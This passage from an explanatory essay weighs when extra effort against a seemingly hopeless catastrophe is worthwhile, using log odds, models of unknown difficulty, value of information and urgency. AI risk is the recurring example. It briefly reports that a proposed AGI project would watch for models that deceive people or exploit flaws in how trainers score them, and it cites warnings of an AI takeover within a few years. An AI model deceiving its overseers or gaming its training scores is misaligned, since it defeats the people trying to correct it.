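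So the right amount of effort here may be either none or a lot. A group that can manage only ten units should work on something else, because it would save more lives that way. The total number of lives saved first exceeds the alternative's at the 21st unit. But once about twelve units of work have been done, each further unit is worth adding because it saves more than 3,000 lives.

A funder who can pay for all 46 units should therefore not judge the programme by what the first one achieves. For one person, the calculation depends on what everyone else will do. Pooling effort doesn't help when a danger is already under fairly good control. At a survival chance of 99%, the first unit achieves as little as it does at 1%, and later units achieve even less.

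Extra effort brings increasing returns in only some problems that look hopeless. Against the single missile, the first interceptor removes ten points of risk and every later one removes less. In the locker search, each searcher removes one point, however many others there are. With seven missiles, though, returns can increase sharply. Raising the defenders' chance against one missile from 52% to 90% would raise their chance of stopping all seven from 1% to only 1.8%, but making the same improvement against every missile would raise it to 48%.

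### Whether despair makes extra effort productive

The case for more effort assumes that despair leaves a problem neglected and that neglect makes additional effort more valuable. The second assumption holds only if effort has diminishing returns. The single-missile example fits this well, because a city with no interceptors gains more from its first interceptor than from any later one.

In the example with 46 units, neglect lowers the value of extra effort rather than raising it. The first unit adds 0.1 points and the last adds about 2.5, so someone with one unit to contribute would do far more good by adding it after 45 others than by going first.

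The claim fails most clearly where a task has a minimum scale. If a town needs ten kilometres of levee, nobody is protected until the last kilometre is built, so adding a second kilometre to the first achieves nothing by itself. The same may be true of research that has to reach a certain quality before anyone can use it, or of a law that needs a majority. If little has been done on such a task, that is a reason to expect little from a small addition and to ask whether anyone can finance the whole task.

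For neglect to make extra effort more valuable, the problem must also lack something the newcomer can supply. If a danger has plenty of researchers but lacks political support, one more researcher adds little, even when total spending on the problem is small.

Even with diminishing returns, neglect has to be severe to make up for a very high risk. Suppose every doubling of the number of workers doubles the odds of survival. One more worker then raises the chance of survival by about *s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *n*, where *s* is the current chance of survival and *n* is the number of people already working on the problem. This gain is larger when the problem is neglected (*n* is small) and smaller when it looks hopeless (*s* is close to zero).

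| Workers | Survival chance | Points added by one more worker |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.25 |

Even if despair has driven nine out of ten workers away from a hopeless-looking problem, the next person to join it achieves less than half as much as the next person to join the even-odds problem. They achieve the same amount only when the hopeless-looking problem has one twenty-fifth as many workers as the even-odds one. Despair might drive away that many workers from some problems, but confirming this would require a count.

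This model also weakens the argument for large joint efforts. In it, each *doubling* of workers adds a fixed amount to the log odds, whereas in the example with 46 units, each *unit* did. If doubling the workers only doubles the odds, returns diminish slightly from the start, and the first newcomer achieves a little more than the average of those who follow. Returns increase at low survival chances only if doubling the workers more than doubles the odds. So the same facts can't support both the claim that a neglected problem offers easy early gains and the claim that a huge coordinated push will be worthwhile because returns increase from the start.

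### Counting progress in log odds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed in April 2022 that people facing a nearly hopeless danger should count their progress in log odds. He was writing about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, and thought humanity would almost certainly fail to solve it in time. Doubling a tiny chance of survival still leaves it at 0% after rounding, which makes it hard to stay motivated. He suggested that people aim instead to help humanity "die with dignity", and he measured dignity by the log odds of survival.

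On this scale, a project that doubles a tiny chance contributes one *bit*, the base-2 logarithmic unit. Ten bits would raise a 0.1% chance of survival to about even odds, and twenty would do the same for a chance of one in a million. Yudkowsky accepted that enough bits would mean survival, but warned readers not to get their hopes up. He also warned against handling uncertainty about the problem's difficulty by planning around whatever convenient assumption would make success possible.

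He published the proposal on April Fools' Day and ended with an exchange that let readers treat it as a joke, but most of the people who replied took it seriously. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted for the sake of argument that maximizing the log odds of survival was the right goal, but found the talk of dignity demotivating and depressing. In card games, playing to your outs means playing for the cards that could still win you the game. A reader who signed as P. wrote that the original post had helped persuade them to try to solve alignment. Another, Yitz, replied that it would strongly demotivate others. These are only a few reactions, but they suggest that hearing a problem is almost hopeless can attract people as well as drive them away, so a gloomy forecast is not enough to show that a field will be neglected.

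Paul Christiano disagreed with most of Yudkowsky's factual claims and disliked most of his wording, but he liked the unit. He thought people with very different views of the danger could more easily agree that a piece of work was worth one bit than that it halved the risk. In his example, Yudkowsky puts the risk at 99% and Christiano puts it at 20%, and a major research success might lower those figures to 98% and 10%. Yudkowsky's figure falls by about a hundredth and Christiano's by half, but the odds of survival roughly double in both cases. Christiano concluded that they would disagree mainly about how doomed humanity was anyway, and much less about how much the work helped.

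Zack M. Davis, another commenter, compared this to picking a combination lock in the dark, without knowing how many dials it has. Learning the first digit makes a correct guess ten times as likely, which is about 3.3 bits of progress. Someone who thinks the lock has three dials and someone who thinks it has ten can agree on that, even if they disagree about whether they will open it.

They may also disagree about whether to keep trying, because the value of effort depends on how many percentage points it adds to the chance of survival. In Christiano's example, the research success is worth one point to Yudkowsky and ten points to Christiano. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, that is 10,000 lives by Yudkowsky's estimate and 100,000 by Christiano's. Bits are a good way to rank projects aimed at the same danger, when each project has a known effect and the starting chance is the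 same for all of them, but a bad way to choose between dangers. One bit raises a survival chance of 50% to 67%, but raises a chance of one in a million only to two in a million. The first gain prevents the catastrophe about 170,000 times as often as the second.

### An objection from expected utility theory

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, objected in the comments that maximizing log odds is an incoherent goal. She judged it by the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy a few consistency axioms acts as if they were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. If survival is all that matters, it can be given a utility of 1 and extinction a utility of 0. The expected utility of any plan then equals the chance of survival under that plan.

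Taylor compared a guaranteed 0.5% chance of survival with an even gamble between a 0.1% chance and a 1% chance.

| | Overall survival chance | Average log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Certain 0.5% | 0.5% | −5.29 |
| Even gamble between 0.1% and 1% | 0.55% | −5.75 |

The gamble is more likely to save humanity, but someone who maximizes average log odds would turn it down. They would even prefer a guaranteed 0.35% chance of saving humanity to the gamble's 0.55%.

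Their choice also depends on when they learn the result of the gamble. Before the coin falls, they can treat the gamble as a single survival chance of 0.55%, with log odds of −5.20, which scores higher than the certain option. Once they imagine seeing the coin, they average the scores of the two possible results, and the certain option scores higher. Taylor pointed out that such a person could have a reason to avoid learning facts about their chances. Looking at the coin would lower their expected score by 0.55 without changing their chance of survival.

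Above a 50% chance of survival, the mistake reverses. Someone maximizing log-odds would choose an even gamble between 99% and 99.9% over a certain 99.5%, even though the gamble gives a slightly lower overall chance of survival.

Vaniver, another commenter, defended the proposal by arguing that people can measure progress in log odds without making average log odds their goal, just as they can measure wealth in dollars without valuing every dollar equally. This resolves the objection that the proposal is incoherent, but it does not settle when someone should act as if log odds were the goal.

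### The comparison with betting

Yudkowsky replied that log odds make sense for the same reason that gamblers bet only a fraction of their bankroll. If a bet has a 51% chance of doubling your stake and a 49% chance of losing it, staking everything gives the highest average return, but doing so ten times in a row leaves you with a 99.9% chance of being broke. Someone who expects more bets later does better to stake a little each time. The Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over many rounds, gives a stake of 2% of the bankroll here.

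According to Yudkowsky, the comparison holds only if people expect later opportunities to improve the log odds, they don't expect later opportunities that simply add a lump of probability, and the process continues until returns start to diminish. *Money wants to be linear, but wants even more to be algorithmic* points out that Kelly betting is compatible with expected utility theory. The same discussion suggests that the rule should gradually become ordinary maximization as the number of rounds falls to one, which maximizing the logarithm of wealth doesn't do.

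We can test the comparison with Taylor's own numbers. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% if nobody does any further work, and that later work multiplies the odds of survival by some factor. The table gives the final chance of survival.

| Later work multiplies the odds by | Even gamble between 0.1% and 1% | Certain 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no later work) | 0.55% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 4.8% |
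| 100 | 29.7% | 33.4% |
| 1,000 | 70.5% | 83.4% |

With little or no later work, the gamble is better, as Taylor said. Once later work improves the odds by more than about thirtyfold, the certain option gives humanity a better chance of survival. A lucky result from the gamble is then partly wasted, because the survival chance can't go above 100%, while an unlucky result leaves later workers too far behind. Choosing by log odds is right in the last two rows and wrong in the first two.

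That makes it important to know whether an estimate already includes later work, a point Taylor raised in her answer to Yudkowsky. Someone who expects large improvements in the future should already give a high chance of survival, since their current estimate ought to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. If 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% already include all future efforts, then the gamble's 0.55% is better than 0.5%, and nothing that happens afterwards can change that.

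Yudkowsky replied that you aim for absolute probabilities in the long term, but for improvements in log odds in the short term, at least until you are past the flat part of the curve. Taylor could see the sense in this as a rule of thumb, and compared it to WalkSAT, a program for solving puzzles with many constraints. WalkSAT changes one variable at a time to reduce the number of broken constraints, even though a solution must satisfy all of them.

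## When nobody knows how hard the problem is

You can only use a success curve if you know roughly where you are on it, and for many dangers nobody knows. An engineer can estimate the cost of a levee fairly well, but nobody can say whether stopping an unfamiliar danger will take a hundred person-years of work or a million. Anyone who calls such a danger uncontrollable, or who thinks a little more work would be enough, is guessing how much work is needed and may be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

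### Spreading the guess over several orders of magnitude

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who gave the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework its quantitative form, modelled such cases in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He assumes that each problem has a threshold of effort, which he calls its difficulty. The problem is completely solved once total effort reaches that threshold, and any smaller amount achieves nothing. The model is meant for problems that need solving only once, such as proving a theorem or changing a law.

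If nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the difficulty, Cotton-Barratt suggests choosing a lowest plausible value *a* and a highest plausible value *b*, and spreading one's belief evenly between them on a logarithmic scale. The difficulty is then as likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 as between 1,000 and 10,000. On a graph, this belief looks like a box of width ln(*b* ÷ *a*), and the chance that a total effort *x* will be enough is the share of the box to the left of *x*:

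chance of success = ln(*x* ÷ *a*) ÷ ln(*b* ÷ *a*)

Differentiating this shows that a small addition *d* raises the chance by about

*d* ÷ (*x* × ln(*b* ÷ *a*))

Suppose that preventing a catastrophe will take between 100 and 1,000,000 person-years of work, and that the world will put in 1,000. On a log scale, the width of the box is ln(10,000), or 9.21, and the distance from 100 to 1,000 is ln(10), or 2.30, so the chance of success is 2.30 ÷ 9.21, or 25%. Ten more person-years would add 10 ÷ (1,000 × 9.21), or about 0.11 percentage points. Doubling the total to 2,000 person-years would add ln(2) ÷ 9.21, or 7.5 points.

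Every doubling inside the box adds the same 7.5 percentage points, but going from 100,000 to 200,000 person-years takes a hundred times as much work as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the ten extra person-years save about 1,100 lives in expectation, even though there is a 99.9% chance that they make no difference.

The box is crude, and Cotton-Barratt lists cases where it fails. If one routine part of the task will take 1,000 person-years, the task cannot succeed with less. If a slow but certain method would take 100,000 person-years, the chance of success jumps when effort reaches that level. He later gave the COVID-19 vaccine as an example of a problem with a high minimum. Nobody could distribute a vaccine to billions of people for $2 million, so raising total spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have made a noticeable difference. Raising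 it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have.

He also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit on the difficulty. After an effort *x* has failed, the chance that one more unit succeeds is α ÷ *x*, where the constant α depends on how thick the distribution's tail is. Both models divide by the effort already spent, so a newcomer to a field of 1,000 people achieves roughly a tenth as much as a newcomer to a field of 100.

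Some evidence supports logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries were arriving at a steady rate while the resources spent on science grew exponentially. We would expect this pattern if each doubling of total effort brought the same number of discoveries. New drug approvals in the United States have also stayed fairly steady while spending grew exponentially. But these records cover whole fields, each with many problems, and Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be better than logarithmic at the start of a field and worse near its end. A catastrophe that has never happened has no such record. The box gives a way to calculate when you know almost nothing, and people who know more should use that knowledge.

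### The chance that no effort is enough

The box assumes that the problem can be solved. A reader asked Cotton-Barratt how long he would expect to practise a levitation spell from *Harry Potter* before it worked. He replied that if a problem may be impossible, you multiply by the chance that it can be solved. If that chance is *p*, working on the problem is worth exactly *p* times what it would be worth if you were sure it could be solved.

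Suppose, then, that there is a 90% chance that no amount of effort can prevent the catastrophe.

| | Certainly soluble | 10% chance of being soluble |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with 1,000 person-years | 25% | 2.5% |
| Points added by 10 more person-years | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| Points added by 1,000 more person-years | 7.5 | 0.75 |

The values fall tenfold, but not to zero. If a million lives are at stake, ten more person-years still save about 110 of them in expectation, or 11 per person-year. That may or may not be better than the alternative. Someone who is 90% sure that a danger is uncontrollable has a reason to value work on it at a tenth of what an optimist would, but they would have to be 99.9% sure to justify valuing it at a thousandth.

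The reason for a gloomy forecast therefore matters too. Two forecasters might both put the baseline risk at 99%. The first is certain that the danger is controllable, but expects the world to spend only 110 person-years on it, barely above the minimum. The second expects the world to spend 1,000 person-years, but thinks there is a 96% chance that no effort is enough. Doubling the effort raises the chance of survival by 7.5 percentage points on the first forecaster's view and by 0.3 on the second's. A single extra person-year adds more than 200 times as much on the first view as on the second, partly because the first forecaster expects far less total work. A rule that doubling the effort doubles the odds of survival would give both of them about one point.

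In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) makes an argument of the second forecaster's kind about artificial intelligence. He argues that alignment is poorly defined, and that it can't be solved where someone does define it concretely. Where it does appear solvable, he adds, solving it would not necessarily prevent the harm, since much of the danger comes from interactions among many people and machines. He concludes that AI safety is a continuing challenge that nobody can solve once and for all. The threshold model doesn't fit a danger like that. Even if he is right on every point, it doesn't follow that effort is useless, since fire brigades save lives every year although nobody has put an end to fires.

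### Relying on a single best guess

The writer Fin Moorhouse warns that replacing the whole range of possible difficulties with one best guess can greatly overstate what extra effort achieves. He has in mind people who argue that the world isn't on track to solve a problem in time, that a concentrated push would probably be enough, and that almost everything at stake therefore depends on the push.

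Suppose the world is going to spend 1,000 person-years on a problem, a group can add 1,000 more, and the group's best guess is that the problem will take 1,500 to solve. If that guess were exactly right, the group would raise the chance of success from 0% to 100%. With the difficulty spread over the box, the same work adds 7.5 percentage points.

Moorhouse doubts that many people make the mistake so openly, but he suspects that some who work on AI overrate the chance that they or their community will be decisive. He recommends "moderate fatalism", which means accepting that you will very probably not make the difference and doing the work anyway if the small chance is worth it. This is not actual fatalism, because Moorhouse believes that effort changes the probability a little.

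Cotton-Barratt replied that a single guess can also make people too gloomy. The midpoint of the box, on its logarithmic scale, is 10,000 person-years. A group that treats this as the true difficulty will conclude that raising the total from 1,000 to 2,000 is pointless, when it would add 7.5 points. A group that uses the arithmetic average, about 109,000, will be even more discouraged. So someone who thinks the next push will decide everything and someone who thinks it can't matter may have the same beliefs about the range but have picked different numbers from it.

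His second reservation was that extra work on an all-or-nothing problem often brings the solution sooner, rather than determining whether anyone ever finds it. If the work brings a malaria vaccine a year earlier, its benefit is the lives the vaccine saves in that year. The main exception he gave is a problem with a deadline, and preventing a catastrophe usually has one.

Averages cause a different error when the stakes and the chance of success depend on each other. In Moorhouse's example, someone flips a coin to choose one of two puzzles and hides the chosen puzzle in a box. You can spend an hour working on it.

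| | Reward | Chance of solving it in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Hard puzzle | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| Easy puzzle | $1 | 99% |

The hour is worth slightly less than $1, because the hard puzzle is worth $1 on average and the easy one 99 cents. Multiplying the average reward, $500.50, by the average chance of success, 49.55%, gives $248. That is far too high because it combines the hard puzzle's large reward with the easy puzzle's high chance of success.

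The same thing happens with dangers whose worst forms are also the hardest to stop. Large asteroids would do the most damage and are the hardest to deflect, so multiplying the average damage by the average chance of deflection would overstate the value of a deflection programme. The same method understates the value of effort when the worst cases are the easiest to prevent. If the $1,000 puzzle were the easy one, the hour would be worth about $495, twice the figure obtained from the averages. Calculating the value of effort in each case before averaging avoids both errors.

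### How far problems differ in tractability

If difficulty can range over many orders of magnitude, one might expect the value of working on different problems to vary just as much. Cotton-Barratt shows why it usually doesn't, using nuclear fusion as an example. He supposes that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion research, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time people have spent 100 times as much as they have so far. His rough formula for the benefit of an extra dollar is

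benefit = (chance of success × annual value) ÷ (annual spending × ln(multiple of past spending))

This gives a benefit of (0.5 × 1,000) ÷ (5 × 4.6), or about $22. If reaching the same 50% chance would take 10,000 times past spending instead of 100 times, the benefit falls only to $11. Because the benefit depends on the logarithm of that multiple, a hundredfold error about difficulty changes it only by a factor of two. But if the chance of ever succeeding is 1% instead of 50%, the benefit falls to 43 cents, which is less than the dollar spent.

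Thomas Kwa used similar reasoning in 2022 to argue that most problems people bother to analyse lie within a hundredfold range of tractability. In his typical case, doubling the resources gives a 10% chance of solving the problem. One doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable than that, and people rarely find one that is also important. A problem ten times less tractable would need about ten doublings, or a thousand times the resources, to reach a 10% chance. Kwa thinks most problems that are soluble in theory are easier than that. For example, he expects that with a thousand times the resources, humanity would have a much better than 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars.

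His argument challenges anyone who sets aside an enormous danger because it is hard to control. If one cause is 300 times as important as another, somewhat greater difficulty won't cancel the difference. In the box model, for uncertainty about difficulty alone to reduce the gain from a doubling to one percentage point, the plausible range would have to cover about 30 orders of magnitude. With the four orders of magnitude used above, an 87% chance that no effort is enough would reduce the gain by the same amount, to one percentage point.

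Kwa allows three exceptions.

- The returns may be far from logarithmic, so that the next doubling in particular buys very little, as with the first few million dollars for a vaccine.
- The problem may be insoluble even in theory.
- Nobody may have a plan of attack. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, because nobody there knew how to begin.

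People who call a danger uncontrollable are usually claiming one of these exceptions. One reader who replied to Kwa cited MIRI's Rob Bensinger, who had said that the institute saw no promising approach to the core problem of AI risk. If that is correct, Kwa's hundredfold range can't be used to rebut the claim that work on AI risk is hopeless. But Bensinger's claim is about the ideas people have now, so a new idea could make it false, and looking for one is a kind of effort.

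Another reader pointed out that the exceptions are likely to be most common among the most neglected problems. He had looked into helping people adapt to extreme heat and could not find any organisation working on it, so he had nowhere to send money. In Kwa's model, this neglect would be a large advantage, because the first few dollars would double total spending many times over. In practice, somebody would first have had to found an organisation that could use the money.

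### What failed attempts reveal

In the box model, spending 1,000 person-years without success rules out every difficulty up to that level, which narrows the box. If the problem is certainly soluble, doubling the effort after that adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 7.5.

When the problem may be impossible, failure is also evidence that it can't be solved. If we start with a 10% chance that the danger is controllable, 1,000 person-years without success lower that chance to 7.7%, and 100,000 lower it to 2.7%. Yet doubling the total effort adds about the same chance of success in both cases, 0.77 percentage points in the first and 0.81 in the second. Continued failure makes it more likely that the problem is impossible, but it also narrows the range of difficulties the problem could have if it is soluble, and these two effects nearly cancel. Each person-year is worth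 much less in the second case because doubling the effort takes a hundred times as much work.

But people usually put their effort into particular approaches, and when one hasn't worked, they have to decide whether the approach is bad or the problem is hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models this choice. Each approach is either valid or flawed. A flawed approach never works, while a valid one succeeds at a random time, which comes sooner on average if the problem is easy. The solver sees only that nothing has worked yet, and can spend resources to think of a new approach at any time.

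In an example with invented numbers, a problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each method for solving it has a 50% chance of being valid. A year's work on a valid method succeeds 90% of the time if the problem is easy and 10% if it is hard. The solver spends a year on method A and fails, then a year on method B and fails again.

| | At the start | After A fails | After A and B fail |
|---|---|---|---|
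| The problem is hard | 50% | 63% | 75% |
| Method A is valid | 50% | 33% | 38% |
| Another year on A would succeed | 25% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| A year on an untried method would succeed | 25% | 20% | 15% |

After method B also fails, the solver has more confidence in method A than before. B's failure suggests that the problem is hard, and if it is hard, one failed year is only weak evidence against A. The chance that another year on A would succeed still falls slightly, but the chance that an untried method would succeed falls faster. If finding new methods also takes effort, going back to A can become the better choice.

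Wu proves that this is a general feature of the best strategy. If the solver knows how hard the problem is, they should give each approach a fixed amount of effort and never return to it. If they don't know, they should alternate between trying new approaches and returning to old ones, and spend longer on both as failures accumulate. So abandoned methods are weaker evidence than they seem that a danger is uncontrollable, especially if people tried each one only briefly.

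Whether to keep looking for new approaches depends on what "hard" means. If a hard problem just takes longer to solve, Wu's solver never permanently stops looking, even if they would not have started had they known the problem was hard. After enough work on the existing approaches, the solver becomes convinced that all of them are flawed. A flawed approach would have failed on an easy problem too, so its failure is not evidence about how hard the problem is, and the solver's estimate of the difficulty gradually returns to its starting point.

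If "hard" means impossible, the solver stops looking after a finite number of approaches, because each thorough failure is some evidence that the problem can't be solved. In the example above, if an easy problem would eventually yield to any valid method and half of all methods are valid, each exhausted method halves the odds that the problem is soluble. Ten of them reduce even odds to about 1 in 1,000. This calculation assumes that the methods are independent. Ten variations on one idea may share the same flaw, in which case their failure is closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

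Researchers may also try fewer approaches than they should. Wu considers an investor who pays an entrepreneur a share of any success but can't observe what the entrepreneur works on. The entrepreneur stays with each idea for too long, because they bear the whole cost of coming up with new ones and receive only part of the reward. A funder who sees such a team fail for years would be wrong to blame all of the failure on the difficulty of the problem.

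Wu's model assumes that the solver has nothing better to do, so its result doesn't justify persisting no matter what else you could do. Tsetlin, McCardle and Winkler, who study business decisions, consider people who do have other projects. They say that to decide when to abandon an unresolved project, you need to know how fast you find new projects and how fast you usually complete one. The faster you find new projects, the less time you should give to one that is stuck.

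### Finding out whether a danger is controllable

One can spend some of the effort on improving a guess about difficulty before acting on it. Suppose a programme against some danger would save 20,000 lives if the danger is controllable and none if it isn't, and the same money would save 3,000 lives elsewhere. With a 10% chance that the danger is controllable, the programme would save 2,000 lives on average, so the money should go elsewhere.

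Now suppose a study could first show whether the danger is controllable. One time in ten, the funder would learn that it is and save 20,000 lives. Otherwise the funder would save 3,000 elsewhere. The average is 2,000 + 2,700 = 4,700 lives, which is 1,700 more than without the study. If the number of lives saved scales with the money left over, the study is worth having even if it takes a third of the budget. Research into whether the programme could work is therefore a better use of money than the alternative, even though funding the programme without that research was a worse one.

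Decision analysts call the difference the *expected value of perfect information*. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) applies the idea to global catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and nuclear war, including uncertainty about how well countermeasures would work. Real studies don't remove all doubt, so the figure is an upper limit on what they are worth. Barrett finds that research is generally worth most when it has a substantial chance of changing the decision. In the example, if the programme could save at most 2,500 lives, no finding would change the decision, so the study would be worthless. If the chance that the danger is controllable were 0.1% instead of 10%, the study would be worth 17 lives.

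Several proposals about AI rest on this reasoning. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a single large project to build human-level AI make it a central priority to find out how hard alignment is. It quotes the AI company Anthropic, which accepts that making advanced AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. The project would track signs of difficulty, such as models that deceive people or exploit flaws in how trainers score them. This information would be valuable because the project could act on it, including by halting development if the work was not on course.

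*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from the same disagreement among experts and recommends preparing for a long pause in development, in case the problem needs more effort than people expect. In the box model, a pause that let total effort grow from 1,000 to 10,000 person-years would add 25 percentage points to the chance of success if the problem is soluble. If it isn't, the pause would help only while it lasted.

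Signs of progress can also be misleading. Cotton-Barratt warns that one part of a problem may contain almost all of the difficulty, so that solving the other parts hardly helps. People tend to solve the easy parts first, so a team that has finished nine tasks out of ten may have learned very little about whether the tenth is possible. A study of difficulty should therefore start with the part that looks most likely to be impossible.

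### Planning for the cases where effort can succeed

If we won't learn in time how hard the problem is, a common piece of advice is to act as though the danger is controllable. Work makes no difference if the danger would have passed anyway, or if nothing can stop it. So, the argument goes, you should plan as if you are in a case where effort decides the outcome.

The advice follows from expected value when every plan under consideration would make a difference in the same cases. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the danger will pass without special effort, a 20% chance that research can stop it and a 50% chance that research can't. When comparing two research projects, you can ignore everything except the 20%, because neither project changes the outcome in the other cases.

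It goes wrong when different plans work in different cases. Suppose a research project would add 10 percentage points to the chance of survival if research can stop the danger. A campaign to halt the dangerous activity would add nothing if research can stop the danger, but 5 points if it can't.

| | Research can stop it (20%) | Research can't stop it (50%) | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research project | 10 points | 0 | 2.0 points |
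| Campaign for a halt | 0 | 5 points | 2.5 points |

Someone who plans only for the case where research succeeds will choose the project, even though the campaign does more good, because they have treated "research can't stop it" as if it meant "nothing can stop it". A plan may also do harm in the cases its supporters ignore, for example by using up political goodwill that a different response would need. An estimate of the plan's value should include that harm.

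Ladish, who advised people to play to their outs, tried to guard against this kind of mistake. A card player knows which cards are in the deck and can wait for the right one, but the world is more complicated. He thinks playing to your outs may therefore mean spending most of your time looking for an out, such as a new research strategy, an unusually able person to recruit or a policy that slows a race between companies. Someone who can't find a real out should keep looking rather than settle for the closest thing to it.

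Yudkowsky had already attacked a looser version of the advice in his April 2022 proposal. He imagined someone with a clever scheme for saving the world who says that everybody is dead if it fails, so they may as well assume it will work. He objected that people don't stop at one such assumption. They make another each time they meet an unwelcome fact, and soon they are planning for a world that is very unlikely to exist. He wrote that if expected value ever justified betting everything on an improbable assumption, you would get to do it exactly once. He added that such schemes take resources from people who are preparing for the situation as it is and who would be best placed to use unexpected good luck.

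The numbers support him. If a plan depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Suppose the plan would cut the risk by 50 points if they all hold. Its expected reduction is 50 × 0.00032, or 0.016 points. A modest plan that needs only one of the assumptions, and would cut the risk by one point if it holds, has an expected reduction of 0.2 points, more than 12 times as much. Yet someone who has stopped noticing the assumptions would think the ambitious plan was 50 times better.

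Ladish answers by distinguishing comfortable assumptions from things that have to go right in any plan that prevents the catastrophe. He expects a successful plan to have several such parts, and thinks it reasonable to choose one and work on it even if the others will probably fail. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the other parts still limit what the work is worth, as with the seven missiles. If a plan has five parts and four of them each have an independent 20% chance of success, raising the fifth part's chance from 20% to 40% lifts the overall chance from 0.03% to 0.06%.

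The assumption of independence matters a great deal here. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky cautions against multiplying a list of probabilities without asking how each would change if the earlier steps had succeeded. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the estimates for the remaining stages should rise.

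The same correction can reverse the comparison between the two plans. Suppose the first of the five assumptions has a 20% chance of being true, and each of the others has a 60% chance if the ones before it are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.2 × 0.6⁴, or 2.6%, about 80 times the earlier figure. The ambitious plan is now worth 1.3 points, more than six times as much as the modest one. Assumptions often support each other like this. A government that has agreed to one difficult treaty is more likely to agree to the inspections that go with it.

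Yudkowsky names two further errors that make success look less likely than it is. People overlook other routes to the goal that might skip some of the stages, and they are reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100%. Someone who lists ten things that must all go right, and cautiously gives each a 70% chance, will put survival below 3%. One critic replied that the best forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, routinely broke questions into stages and were accurate. Breaking up the question is therefore useful if each estimate assumes the earlier stages succeeded and the list allows for other routes. A claim that a danger is almost uncontrollable needs the same check when it rests on a long list of things that must all go right.

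## What a near deadline changes

A near deadline usually means people can do less work in total to prevent a catastrophe. This makes success less likely, but it can also make each person's contribution worth more. Some work that would otherwise help is useless because nobody could finish it in time.

### Three meanings of urgency

People call a danger urgent when the catastrophe is near, when its yearly probability is high, or when the last opportunity to prevent it is about to pass. Paul Christiano's November 2026 warnings about AI involve all three. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he told his Toronto audience there was a high risk of a takeover within three years and a meaningful one within six to twelve months. In his interview with Patel, he put the chance over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year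 unless developers slow down. He thinks AI companies may need up to twelve months to secure their systems against theft, so this may be their last chance to start.

The three kinds of urgency affect the choice between acting now and waiting in different ways. Suppose a flood will sooner or later kill 10,000 people in a coastal town unless the town builds a wall. The water is equally likely to come from the river or the sea, and the town can afford only one wall. A year-long survey would show which wall it needs. The table gives the expected number of lives saved. Every row except the last assumes that a wall takes almost no time to build.

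| | Build now, on a guess | Survey first, then build |
|---|---|---|
| The flood is due in ten years | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 10% chance of the flood each year | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| 60% chance of the flood each year | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| The flood is due in ten years, and a wall takes ten years to build | 5,000 | 0 |

If the town knows the date of the flood and can build quickly, it loses nothing by waiting, even if the flood is due in two years. A near date matters only because it leaves less time to learn and to build. If the flood instead has a high chance of coming each year, no period is safe, so the survey is worth delaying the wall for at 10% a year but not at 60%. If the wall takes ten years to build and the flood is ten years away, the town has to start today.

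The survey is valuable only because the town can't undo a mistake. If it could move a badly placed wall for free, it should build at once and move the wall later if necessary. At a 10% yearly chance, that would save 9,500 lives, 500 more than waiting. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its *option value*. It usually favours waiting, because money spent on the wrong thing can't be recovered. But a catastrophe or a missed last chance can't be undone either, so when delay could bring one of those, keeping your options open may mean acting now.

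Waiting also has to bring useful information. If the survey raised the town's chance of choosing the right wall only from 50% to 55%, waiting would save 4,950 lives at a 10% yearly chance of disaster, slightly fewer than guessing now. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (19 March 2026) that waiting for certainty about AI is a mistake of this sort. He expects people to remain unsure when AI will transform the world until it is about to happen, when only the bluntest responses will be possible. Uncertainty also doesn't allow a government to pick the date it likes best. Ord compares that to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't erupt because the experts consider that credible too.

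### Which work should come first

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), written when the danger from AI seemed decades away, Ord gave one main reason to leave work until later, which he called *nearsightedness*. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may discover that AI was not the greatest danger, that policy mattered more than research, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

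He set four considerations against this.

- *Course setting* means finding out whether people are working on the wrong thing and redirecting them. The sooner they change direction, the less effort they waste.
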